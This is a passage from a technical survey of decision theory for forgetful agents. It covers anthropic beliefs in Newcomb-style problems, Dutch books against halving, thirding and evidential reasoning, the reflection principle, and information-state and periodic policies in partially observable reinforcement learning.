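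UDT also requires fixed initial beliefs from which to judge policies. *CDT=EDT=UDT* treats choosing these beliefs as an unsolved problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics or the results of their own calculations. Such an agent changes its probabilities just by thinking longer, so it is unclear which stage of its thinking should count as the start.

### Agents that others predict

The transparent-boxes case is a variant of *Newcomb's problem*, the standard case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. In the original, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, since doing so is evidence that it is full. A causal agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already inside. The best policy to choose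 in advance is to take only the opaque box.

A causal agent may reach the same decision if it thinks it might be the predictor's simulation. If it is, its choice determines whether the opaque box is full. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, it values taking only the opaque box more highly by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. The same reasoning applies to the transparent boxes. An agent that plans to leave the small box, and thinks it equally likely to be simulated or real, values leaving it at $1,000. It values taking both at only $600, the average of the $100 the real agent would get if the simulated agent took both and the $1,100 it would get if only the real agent did.

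Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this approach extends. In their model, other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, depend on the agent's policy. A *dependence function* gives the probability that they act in a certain way for each policy the agent might have.

One of their examples is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a fair coin and either fills the opaque box at random or simulates the agent and acts on the result. There are then 1.5 copies of the agent on average, of which 0.5 are simulated, so thirding beliefs give a probability of ⅓ to being a simulation. Under these beliefs, taking only the opaque box is better than taking both by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. Evaluated in advance, it is better by $499,000.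 This is 1.5 times as much, which matches the derivative formula because 1.5 is the expected number of copies.

Other dependence functions are more complicated. Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to cooperate or to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, forgetting her first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does and 2 if neither does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

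$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$$

Dorothea does best by cooperating about 88% of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 2.19, compared with 2.08 if she always or never cooperates. Cooper and colleagues show that she can model each of Theodora's decisions as the result of three simulations of Dorothea. Theodora follows the majority choice of the simulations with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. Since Theodora decides twice, there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should assign a probability of 1/7 to being the real one. With that belief, the best advance policy passes the causal test.

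This exact method works only if the dependence function is a suitable polynomial. In a second version of the story, F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1, which no fixed number of simulations can reproduce. For other continuous functions, Cooper and colleagues use a sequence of simulation models whose best policies approach those of the original problem. For differentiable functions, they can instead let the imagined simulations vary with the agent's policy to match the function's local behaviour. They also define a rule that assigns the beliefs directly, without imagining simulations, and prove that it supports the same policies as the simulation method for differentiable functions.

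If the dependence function jumps, no reasonable theory of beliefs about one's position can always make the best policy acceptable to a causal agent. The positive results also require that, once everyone's policies are fixed, their actions at different times are independent random draws. These results show only that the best policy passes the causal test, and inferior policies may pass it too.

The beliefs need a justification when nobody is running a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that shares its relevant behaviour or function, including a prediction in someone else's mind. This is easier to accept for a program that runs the agent's code than for a twin who only thinks like the agent.

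The policy being supported is best in an evidential sense, which a causal agent need not accept. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent that could commit at any later time would still commit to taking both boxes.

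## Whether a forgetful agent can be led into a sure loss

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, even though together they lose money whatever happens. Philosophers use Dutch books to test beliefs and decision rules, including those the absentminded driver might apply at an intersection.

Applied to plans, the argument has three premises. First, when an agent's later choices conflict with its plan, a bookmaker can find a series of bets that the agent will accept when each is offered. Second, the agent loses money on the series in every outcome. Third, an agent that accepts a sure loss when it could have declined every bet is irrational. If all three hold, a rational agent's later choices never conflict with its plan.

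### What makes a book fair

The driver seems easy to lead into a sure loss. With thirding beliefs, he values his best plan at 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an intersection. A bookmaker could buy the trip's payoff from him in the bar for 1.40 and sell it back at the first intersection for 1.50. The driver would lose 0.10 wherever he ended up.

However, the bookmaker has to know which intersection is first. If the driver knows that the offer comes only there, he can infer where he is, so he values the trip at 4/3 and refuses. A bookmaker who can't tell the intersections apart either must make the offer at every one. The driver then buys an average of 5/3 claims per trip, for an average total of 2.50. He receives 2.67 on average, because he holds two claims on every trip that pays anything, so the bookmaker loses money on average.

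In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock proposed that in such cases the bookmaker should be able to go through the same experience as the agent, with the same memory loss, and still offer the bets. Conitzer adopts this standard and points out that such a bookmaker could announce the whole betting strategy in advance, because the offers would give the agent no new information.

### A bet against halving beliefs

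Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that exploits halving beliefs in the problem these beliefs are named after. A chance move goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent then faces the same decision once after left or twice after right. Each time, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1.10 if the move was left and loses $1 if it was right. The agent gives left a probability of ½, so it values the bet at ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = $0.05 and accepts. Because it accepts twice after right, it either gains $1.10 or loses $2 overall, each with probability ½.

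The agent now loses $0.45 on average, but not for certain. One more bet makes the loss certain. Before the chance move, the bookmaker offers to pay the agent $1.60 after a move to the right in return for $1.50 after a move to the left, a bet the agent also values at $0.05.

| | After left | After right |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the chance move | −1.50 | +1.60 |
| Bets at the visits | +1.10 | −2.00 |
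| Total | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Hitchcock constructed a book of this kind for the Sleeping Beauty problem, where each visit is a waking that Beauty later forgets. The bookmaker needs no private information because the offer is the same at every visit.

The Dutch book works only if the agent evaluates each bet on its own. An evidential agent expects to accept at both visits after right or at neither, so it values the repeated bet at ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −$0.45 and refuses. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this refusal to defend halving, and argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem in any case. A causal agent with thirding beliefs also refuses, because it values the bet at ⅓ × 1.10 − ⅔ × 1 = −$0.30.

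Thirding protects a causal agent more generally. Suppose that accepting a bet does not change which situations come later or what other bets are worth. Let b(h) be the gain from a bet at point h, let N(X) be the expected number of visits to the information set X, and let μ stand for thirding beliefs. Judged in advance, the expected total from all the bets the agent accepts is

$$\sum_X N(X)\sum_{h\in X}\mu(h\mid X)\,b(h)$$

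The agent accepts a bet at X only if the inner sum is positive, so the total is positive too, and the bets cannot lose money in every outcome. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that in decision problems with this structure, called *additive*, a causal agent with thirding beliefs always maximises its expected payoff as judged in advance, while one with halving beliefs sometimes does not. Forgetting alone therefore does not expose an agent to a sure loss from separate bets, provided the bookmaker knows no more than the agent.

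Outside additive problems, an agent can lose money without having a mistaken belief. In another of Conitzer's examples, Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 for never pressing Right, $300 for pressing it once, nothing for pressing it twice and $100 for pressing it three times. Suppose she is sure that her presses on the other two days match each other. Pressing Right today then earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button she presses on those days. She therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although pressing Left every day would have earned her $200. Halvers and thirders agree on her beliefs here, since each day is equally likely, and her loss comes from failing to coordinate her choices.

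### A book against evidential reasoning

Hitchcock's bets do not guarantee a loss for evidential agents with halving beliefs, but Conitzer constructs a set of bets that does so for evidential agents with either halving or thirding beliefs. In his setup, Beauty wakes on Monday and on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. A fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second fair coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

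Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In every white or black room, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The four sequences of rooms are equally likely.

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
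| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +18 | +18 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the first bet, which is worth 1 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three sequences include a white room, each exactly once, so she gives each sequence a probability of ⅓. Halving and thirding give the same probabilities here because she never sees the same colour twice and so is not absentminded.

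A causal agent refuses the second bet because she expects it to pay ⅔ × 33 = 22, which is less than its price. An evidential agent notices that the white and black rooms present the same problem with the colours exchanged, so if she accepts now, she should expect to accept in a black room too. She therefore values accepting at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, although always accepting has an expected value of −3 before the experiment. The values differ because in the white room she knows that the sequence "black, grey" did not occur, so she counts the black-room bets that win but not the one that loses.

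She could avoid the loss by treating her choice as evidence only about choices at the same information set. The proof that evidential agents with halving beliefs can keep the best plan relies on this assumption, which Conitzer finds hard to justify. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well, unless we have reason to think the side matters.

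The Dutch book does not depend on forgetting. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who forget nothing, share a bank account and reason alike. One wakes for the white rooms and the other for the black ones. If they follow evidential decision theory, they accept the same losing bets.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct a different scenario in which a causal agent also accepts a series of bets that is sure to lose. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* questions whether such losses are a sign of irrationality. It describes a game in which every player's partner uses the same decision theory as the player, and causal agents lose $5 while evidential agents gain $5 on average. With a causal partner, a causal agent that declined would face an expected loss of $15, so losing $5 is the best it can do.

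An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, including which bets to accept, avoids all these Dutch books. Declining every bet yields zero, so a policy with a sure loss is never the best one.

### Whether only 0.53 protects the driver

In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2023) argue that the driver should continue with a probability of about 0.53, and that only this solution protects him from a sure loss. Their model combines three destinations with two moments, when a driver would reach the first and the second intersection. For each destination, the driver initially considers both moments equally likely. A driver who took the first exit is already in the disastrous area at the second moment, so seeing an intersection rules out that combination.

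Ordinary Bayesian updating on this evidence produces thirding beliefs. If the driver continues with probability p, the updated probabilities are 2p²/(1 + p) for the motel and 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p) for home, so the expected payoff is

$$\frac{2p^2+8p(1-p)}{1+p}=\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p}$$

It is highest when 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, which gives p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

An evidential agent with thirding beliefs maximises the same expression. Milano and Perea acknowledge the agreement but say that their solution does not depend on evidential decision theory. However, they assume in their calculation that whatever the driver chooses now, he also chooses at the other intersection, which is the evidential assumption.

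Their argument about sure losses concerns bets on whether the driver will reach a safe place, meaning home or the motel. Before the trip, he gives this the probability p. Let r be the probability he gives it at an intersection. Milano and Perea prove that no pair of bets, one offered in the bar and one at every intersection, can guarantee a loss if and only if

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=2\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

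The factor of 2 arises because a driver who reaches a safe place passes two intersections and so takes the second bet twice.

This condition restricts how the driver's beliefs change but does not determine p. A driver with thirding beliefs who continues with probability 2/3 has r = 4/5. His odds of reaching a safe place are 2 to 1 in the bar and 4 to 1 at an intersection, so he is as safe from these bets as a driver who uses 0.53. Milano and Perea claim, more precisely, that only their plan is both immune to these bets and optimal at an intersection. This claim depends on how the driver judges optimality, because 2/3 is also optimal there for a causal agent with thirding beliefs.

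Their driver also treats bets differently from exits. He lets both exit choices vary together, but when he considers a bet, he ignores the one at the other intersection because he cannot control it. If he treated bets like exits, a bookmaker could exploit him. Suppose the first bet pays 3.90 if he ends up in the disastrous area and costs 2.10 otherwise, while the bet at each intersection costs 4 if he ends up in that area and pays 1 otherwise. With p = 0.53, the first bet is worth about 0.7 to him. At an intersection, he gives himself a 0.69 probability of reaching a safe place and winning both intersection bets, so he values accepting at 0.69 × 2 − 0.31 × 4 = 0.14. He therefore accepts every bet and loses 0.10 wherever he ends up.

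The theorem rules out halving beliefs, under which r equals p, but only because it assumes the driver evaluates bets one at a time. An evidential driver with halving beliefs would refuse the losing bets. The plan of continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore safe from these bets under both pairings that support it, and it earns 1.33 per trip instead of 1.28.

Milano and Perea agree that the driver should choose 2/3 if he must decide in the bar and cannot change his mind. If he can choose on the road, they recommend 0.53 and conclude that he cannot rationally commit to either. This conflict could cost him money. Suppose he can pay 0.05 in the bar to fix his coin at 2/3, and 0.03 at each intersection to use a different coin there. He pays in the bar because the fixed coin raises the value of the trip by almost 0.06. At an intersection, switching to 0.53 seems to raise the trip's value from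 1.60 to 1.67, and he expects the switching fees to total only about 0.05, so he pays again. He has then spent at least 0.08 to use the coin he would have used anyway. If he foresaw the switch, he would not pay for the fixed coin, but he would still earn less than with the best plan.

Milano and Perea's other model avoids the conflict by changing what absentmindedness means. The driver may fail to notice the first exit, the second, both or neither, and he drives past any exit he fails to notice. When he notices an exit, he learns that he will not miss both. This does not affect which plan is better, because missing both would take him to the motel under either plan. Suppose he has a 0.3 chance of missing only the first exit and a 0.2 chance of missing both. Planning to exit is then worth 1.4 in the bar and 1.5 when he notices an exit, while continuing is worth 1 at both times. The driver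 in the original story has a different problem, because he notices every exit but forgets it afterwards.

### Whether forgetting is itself irrational

Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational agent's present beliefs should agree with the beliefs it expects to have later. If P₁ stands for its beliefs now and P₂ for its beliefs at a later time, his *reflection principle* requires that

$$P_1\big(A\mid P_2(A)=r\big)=r$$

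Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, someone who knows that tomorrow they will be 80% confident of rain should be 80% confident of it now. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates the principle is open to a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets offered at different times that together guarantee a loss. Rescorla (2016) reports in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some philosophers find the principle so implausible that they conclude something must be wrong with diachronic Dutch book arguments.

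Forgetting provides some of the best counterexamples. In a case from William Talbott, a man who has just eaten spaghetti is certain that he did. He also knows that in a year he will have forgotten the meal and will judge only by how often he eats spaghetti. If that is one evening in ten, his confidence will then be 10%, but it would be absurd for him to lower it to 10% now.

In Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La example, guardians toss a fair coin and send a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains if it lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. If she comes by sea, they replace her memories of the voyage with false memories of the mountains. If she comes through the mountains, she is certain during the crossing that the coin landed heads. After she arrives, she should give heads a probability of only ½, even though she has lost no memories, because she would remember the mountains either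 way.

A bookmaker can exploit the man who ate spaghetti by charging him $0.95 tonight for a claim that pays $1 if he had spaghetti, then buying an identical claim from him in a year for $0.15, which leaves him $0.80 worse off. But a bookmaker who had also forgotten the meal would have to make the later offer for every evening. Over ten evenings, the man would lose $0.80 once and sell nine worthless claims for $0.15 each, leaving him $0.55 ahead. The sure loss therefore depends on the bookmaker's better memory. The same is true in Shangri-La, where a bookmaker with the traveller's memories could not restrict an offer to those who came through the mountains.

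The absentminded driver also violates the principle. With the best plan and thirding beliefs, he thinks in the bar that his chance of arriving safely is 2/3, and knows that at the first intersection he will think it is 4/5. Milano and Perea cite a result by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that explains why this need not make him irrational. The principle can fail if the agent will not recognise the later time when it comes, and the driver cannot recognise the first intersection.

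Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherent beliefs from those that reveal self-doubt, and places violations of reflection in the second group. People who expect to forget something have reason not to trust their later beliefs, but their present beliefs can still be coherent. Briggs considers this distinction more important than whether the bets are made all at once or over time.

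In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that what an agent ought to believe depends only on its mental state at the time. Its past beliefs matter only through their effects on that state, and it should treat its beliefs about its own past and future attitudes the same way as its beliefs about other people's. In one of his arguments, a teletransporter destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Hedden argues that we can work out what each copy should believe from her present evidence without first settling whether she is the same person as the original.

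On this view, an agent that has forgotten something has less evidence but has not broken any rule of rationality. Losses spread over time also resemble those of the two people with a joint account, who may each have chosen reasonably. The view also bears on the dispute about beliefs, because Schwarz has argued that halving is the most plausible answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem if there are genuine norms about how beliefs should change over time, and that thirding follows if there are none.

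### Keeping to an adopted plan

Edward McClennen defended the opposite view of plans in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even at points where it would choose differently if it considered only what lay ahead. A *sophisticated* agent instead predicts its later choices and plans around them. McClennen argued that a resolute agent can carry out the best plan without paying to bind itself or settling for an inferior plan, as a sophisticated agent may have to. He was mainly concerned with people whose attitudes to risk violate expected-utility theory, but his argument also applies to the driver. A resolute driver earns 4/3 per trip and does not need a fixed coin.

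Under Hedden's principles, resolution can hardly be a separate requirement, because a past decision matters only through its effect on the agent's present state. But an agent that remembers its plan can treat it as evidence of what it will do elsewhere. A causal driver with thirding beliefs who does this is still only indifferent between keeping to 2/3 and departing from it, while a resolute driver uses 2/3 because he planned to. Resolution also solves the problem in which an agent chooses left or right twice, because a resolute agent plans to go right both times and does so.

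In the coin problem, an agent that sticks to its plan gives up nothing it could have obtained, because going on after tails is better only if the agent can also change its later call. The two views conflict more sharply over the transparent boxes. McClennen's argument supports leaving the extra $100, but an agent that considers only the effects of its present choice, and is sure that it is not the predictor's simulation, has no reason to leave it.

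## Summaries as the state of a policy

An agent that forgets has no reason to depart from its best plan if its memory holds everything that bears on future reward. It then needs neither resolve nor a theory about where it is to keep to the plan. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) give two conditions on memory that guarantee this, and they bound how much reward the agent can lose if its memory meets those conditions only approximately.

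### Two conditions on a summary

The agent state $Z_t$ is a compressed version of the history $H_t$. It is an *information state* if two equations hold for every history and every action:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t\mid H_t,A_t]=\bar r(Z_t,A_t)$$

$$\mathbb{P}(Z_{t+1}\mid H_t,A_t)=\bar P(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t,A_t)$$

The first equation means that the reward $R_t$ of each action can be predicted as well from the agent state alone as from the whole history. The second means the same for the next agent state. In the coin problem, the memory "call now" does not satisfy the first equation, because calling heads is worth 3 after one of the two histories that lead to this memory and 0 after the other.

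An information state can still leave out much of what an agent observes. Suppose a television in the room shows random pictures that affect nothing else. An agent that ignores the screen cannot predict what it will see next, but it can predict its rewards and what its memory will hold next, which is all the conditions require.

The standard example is the *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state of the environment given the history. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. At each step the agent can open a door or wait for a hint, and each hint is right 80% of the time. After one "left" hint, the probability that the prize is behind the left door is 0.8, and after two it is 0.94. After one "left" and one "right", in either order, it is 0.5, the same as after no hints. An agent that keeps only this probability forgets which hints it received,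 but the probability is all it needs to predict the next hint and the result of opening either door.

An agent must know how the environment works to update a belief state, and a learning agent usually doesn't. Some problems have an information state that can be updated without that knowledge. Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine whose wear can't be seen until someone stops it for an inspection. The machine's condition after the last inspection and any repair, together with the time since then, is an information state however fast the machine wears.

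A window of recent observations and actions is usually not an information state, and Sinha and Mahajan use it as their counterexample. Once the sign has dropped out of the delivery robot's window, the window can look the same whichever sign the robot saw, but the right entrance still depends on the sign. A window is enough if nothing older than its contents affects what comes next. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) note in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that if a system's next step depends on at most the last k states, one can always redefine the state to include all k, so that the present state is enough for prediction.

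*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) adds that a window of recent history must include the agent's actions as well as its observations, because otherwise the agent cannot reconstruct its belief even in simple systems. A deterministic agent can reconstruct its actions from a complete log of observations, but often not from a window, because those actions may have depended on observations that are no longer in the window. If the window includes both, the error in the belief shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

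### Planning backwards

*Dynamic programming* finds a best policy by starting at the last step and working back to the first. With an information state, the planner computes a value for each agent state z at each step:

$$V_t(z)=\max_a\Big\{\bar r(z,a)+\gamma\sum_{z'}\bar P(z'\mid z,a)\,V_{t+1}(z')\Big\}$$

The value after the last step is zero. Subramanian and colleagues prove that choosing the maximising action in each agent state does as well as any policy, including those that use the whole history.

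The proof also works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters. By the first condition, the agent state predicts that reward as well as the history does, so the best action and its value depend on the agent state alone. Suppose this is true from step t + 1 onwards. At step t, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next agent state. By the first condition, the reward depends on the history only through the current agent state, and by the second, so do the probabilities of the next agent state. The claim therefore holds at step t too.

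For tasks with no last step, the paper uses discounting to show that the values converge to a unique solution, provided that $\bar r$ and $\bar P$ are the same at every step. A single fixed rule is then best.

The policy is time-consistent because it is optimal from every history, not just on average. All histories that lead to the same agent state share a best action and have the same expected future reward, so the agent does not need to know which one occurred. If it replans partway through, it will not find a better plan than its original one.

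This result covers agents that Kline's theorem leaves out. An agent that keeps only its belief about the two doors lacks A-loss recall, because chance alone determines whether it hears "left, right" or "right, left". Kline's condition guarantees consistency for all possible payoffs, and some payoffs would break consistency here, such as a bonus for correctly naming the first hint at the end. The conditions for an information state need to hold only for the problem's actual rewards. With that bonus, the belief about the doors would no longer be an information state.

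The door-opener can also be absentminded, since its belief may return to 0.5 many times in one run. The dispute between halving and thirding doesn't affect which action it should take, because the same action is best on every visit to that belief.

The two conditions are stricter than they need to be. Suppose a coin toss the agent has forgotten determines whether 10 is added to every later reward, whatever the agent does. The agent can no longer predict its rewards from memory, but the best action is the same either way. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) applies this idea to problems with two actions, outcomes on a plane and costs equal to the squared distance from a goal. It identifies statistics that preserve the difference in cost between the actions for every goal. It also calculates the loss that no memory can prevent, which arises when several hidden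 states fit the same history but have no best action in common.

### Summaries that almost meet the conditions

In practice a summary rarely meets the conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore allow two errors. The first, ε, is the largest error in predicting the reward from the agent state instead of the history. The second, δ, is the largest distance between the true probabilities of the next agent state and those that the planner uses. If the planner treats its approximate model as exact and computes a policy π from it, then for every history h

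$$V(h)-V^{\pi}(h)\;\le\;\frac{2\,(\varepsilon+\gamma\rho\delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here V(h) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from h onwards, and $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the expected return of π. The factor ρ reflects how much the agent's expected return differs between agent states. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, ρ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values in the planner's model. The 2 appears because the planner's estimate can differ both from the best attainable value and from the policy's actual value.

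An example shows how to use the bound. A machine contains one of two parts, each suited to a different mode. In the right mode, the machine earns 1.05 a day and has a 1% chance of breaking down for good. In the wrong mode, it earns 0.95 and has a 2% chance of breaking down. The agent sees which part is installed on the first day, but its summary records only whether the machine still works. The planner assumes that either mode earns 1 a day with a 1.5% chance of a breakdown.

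The reward error ε is 0.05, and δ is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. With γ = 0.9, a working machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.985) ≈ 8.81 in the planner's model and a broken one is worth nothing, so ρ is about 4.41. The bound is

$$\frac{2\,(0.05+0.9\times 4.41\times 0.01)}{0.1}\approx 1.79$$

Suppose the planner always picks the first mode, since the two look identical to it. If the part suits the second mode, the machine earns 8.05 in total instead of 9.63, a loss of 1.58, which is close to the bound. If both types of part are equally common, the average loss is 0.79.

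Because the bound holds from every history, it also limits how inconsistent the plan can become. Whatever the agent believes about its past, it can expect to gain at most 1.79 by switching to another policy for the remainder.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon lengthens. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward error is zero and δ is 0.01, the loss is at most γδ/(1 − γ)². This bound is 0.9 out of a possible total of 10 when γ = 0.9, but 99 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) modifies the proof for policies that act on groups of histories and obtains a better bound.

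*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to accept some loss of information in a summary. A task without a fixed end has infinitely many possible histories, but a learner can visit only finitely many agent states in finite time. It can therefore learn to act almost optimally after every history only if its summary has finitely many values.

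However, a summary that is too small unavoidably worsens performance. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) proves a lower bound on the performance lost by any policy with B bits of memory. For example, an agent might read one of eight equally likely codes and have to enter it later. Two bits of memory can take only four values, so the agent can enter at most four different codes and will be wrong at least half the time, unless it stores the code somewhere else. The paper extends this reasoning to discounted POMDPs using Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to the probability of error.

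### When the conditions fail

An agent-state policy can use the same rule at every step or change its rule over time, and the rules can be deterministic or random. These choices don't affect the best attainable reward if the agent state is an information state, but otherwise they can affect it greatly. Sinha and Mahajan show this effect with two examples from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024).

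In the first example, an agent starts in cell 1 of an endless row and chooses action 0 or action 1 at each step. Action 0 is right in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on, with the gap growing by one each time. Action 1 is right everywhere else. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to cell 1. The agent observes only whether its cell number is odd or even, and its agent state is its latest observation.

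Nothing in this environment is random, so an agent with full memory always knows its cell. It earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. An agent with a fixed deterministic rule has only four rules to choose from. The best is always to take action 0, which earns 1 in cell 1, earns 1 in cell 2, costs 1 in cell 3 and then starts again:

$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3}\approx 4.02$$

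Taking action 0 on odd cells and action 1 on even cells yields 0.53. Both rules that take action 1 on odd cells keep the agent in cell 1 forever, for a total of −10.

The agent is absentminded because it sees "odd" in both cell 1 and cell 3 and cannot tell them apart, although they require different actions. A clock solves this problem completely, because an agent that makes no mistakes is in cell t at step t. A policy that varies with time can therefore prescribe the right action at each step and earn the full 10. Randomising without a clock does not achieve this. The best fixed random rule found by simulation earned a return negligibly different from 4.02.

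A clock that counts without limit is impractical for a learning agent, which would have to learn a new rule for every step. Sinha and colleagues therefore study *periodic* policies, which cycle through L rules. This amounts to adding a clock with L positions to the agent state. An exhaustive search over deterministic policies gave these results at γ = 0.9:

| Period L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
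|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total reward | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A longer period is guaranteed to do at least as well only if it is a multiple of the shorter one, because the clock has to stay in step with the row. With a period of three, the agent can earn 7.48 by taking the right action in cells 1 to 5 and the wrong one in cell 6, which sends it back to cell 1 just as its cycle restarts. If it also took the right action in cell 6, it would reach cell 8 at a point in its cycle when it takes the wrong action. It would then lose another point in cell 1 before the cycle restarted, and earn only 7.03. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) builds the same kind of clock into a learning algorithm.

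In the second example, the best fixed rule randomises. There are three hidden states, and the agent observes nothing. Action 0 gives rewards of −1, 0 and 2 in the three states, while action 1 gives −0.5 in each. Action 1 therefore has the higher immediate reward in the first state and action 0 in the other two, but the agent cannot tell the states apart. If it takes action 1 with probability p at every step, the hidden state has fixed transition probabilities $P_p$ and average rewards $r_p$, and the expected total discounted reward from the first state is the first entry of $(I-\gamma P_p)^{-1}r_p$. At γ = 0.9 this is highest at p ≈ 0.39.

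An online post, *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*, gives a simpler example. Action A is right in one of two hidden states and action B in the other. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action gets −1 at every step except perhaps the first. One that chooses between A and B with equal probability at each step gets 0 on average. One that alternates between them makes at most one mistake, because a mistake leaves the state unchanged and the next action is then right. If both starting states are equally likely and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the expected discounted returns of the three policies are −9, 0 and 9. Randomising helps here for the same reason it helps the driver, but keeping track of whether the step is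 odd or even helps more.

A clock can make up for a forgotten fact. Sinha and colleagues describe a corridor of 2n identical cells that ends in a junction. At the start the agent sees whether its goal lies up or down from the junction, but afterwards it sees only whether it is in the corridor or at the junction. A fixed rule that acts on a window of observations and actions needs a window longer than the corridor. A policy with a period of three needs only the latest observation, however long the corridor is. The agent stores the goal's direction in its timing, much as the coin-caller stored the toss in its first action. It sets off at once if the goal is up and waits one step if it is down. In the corridor it moves on the first two steps of each cycle and pauses on the third. It reaches the junction on the second step of a cycle if the goal is up and on the third if it is down, so it can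 work out from the clock which way to turn.

### The designer's approach

Ordinary backward planning fails when the agent state is not an information state. In the coin problem, the planner would start with the call, whose value depends on how likely heads is at that point. That probability depends on the rule for the first choice, which the planner has not chosen yet. If the planner treats heads and tails as equally likely, the call is worth 1.5, so it chooses to stop after either face and gets 2, although the best plan is worth 2.5.

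In a talk at Cornell University, Mahajan (2025) traces the difficulty to the information passed from one step to the next. If each step has its own decision-maker, a later one may not know what an earlier one knew. The planner therefore faces a team problem, and engineers have methods for planning for teams whose members have different information.

One of these methods is the *designer's approach*, which Mahajan developed for two-agent systems from an idea that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1973. The designer is an outside planner who knows how the environment works but observes nothing while the agent acts. Instead of choosing an action, the designer chooses a whole decision rule $\pi_t$ at each step, which assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every agent state. The designer keeps track of the joint probability of each environment state s and agent state z:

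$$\xi_t(s,z)=\mathbb{P}(S_t=s,\;Z_t=z)$$

This distribution and the chosen rule together determine the expected reward at step t:

$$r(\xi_t,\pi_t)=\sum_{s,z,a}\xi_t(s,z)\,\pi_t(a\mid z)\,r(s,a)$$

They also determine the next distribution. The designer takes each combination of s and z, applies the rule, and works out where the environment and the memory update φ would lead:

$$\xi_{t+1}(s',z')=\sum_{s,z,a,y'}\xi_t(s,z)\,\pi_t(a\mid z)\,P(s',y'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{z'=\phi(z,y',a)\}$$

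No chance remains in this calculation, because the distribution already accounts for it. The distribution ξ is therefore an information state for the designer's own problem, and the designer can plan backwards by solving

$$V(\xi)=\max_{\pi}\big\{r(\xi,\pi)+\gamma\,V(\xi')\big\}$$

where ξ′ is the distribution that follows from ξ and π.

In the coin problem, let a be the probability that the coin fell heads and the agent is waiting to call, and let b be the same for tails. The best call is then worth 3 times the larger of a and b. Without discounting, the designer compares four rules for the first step:

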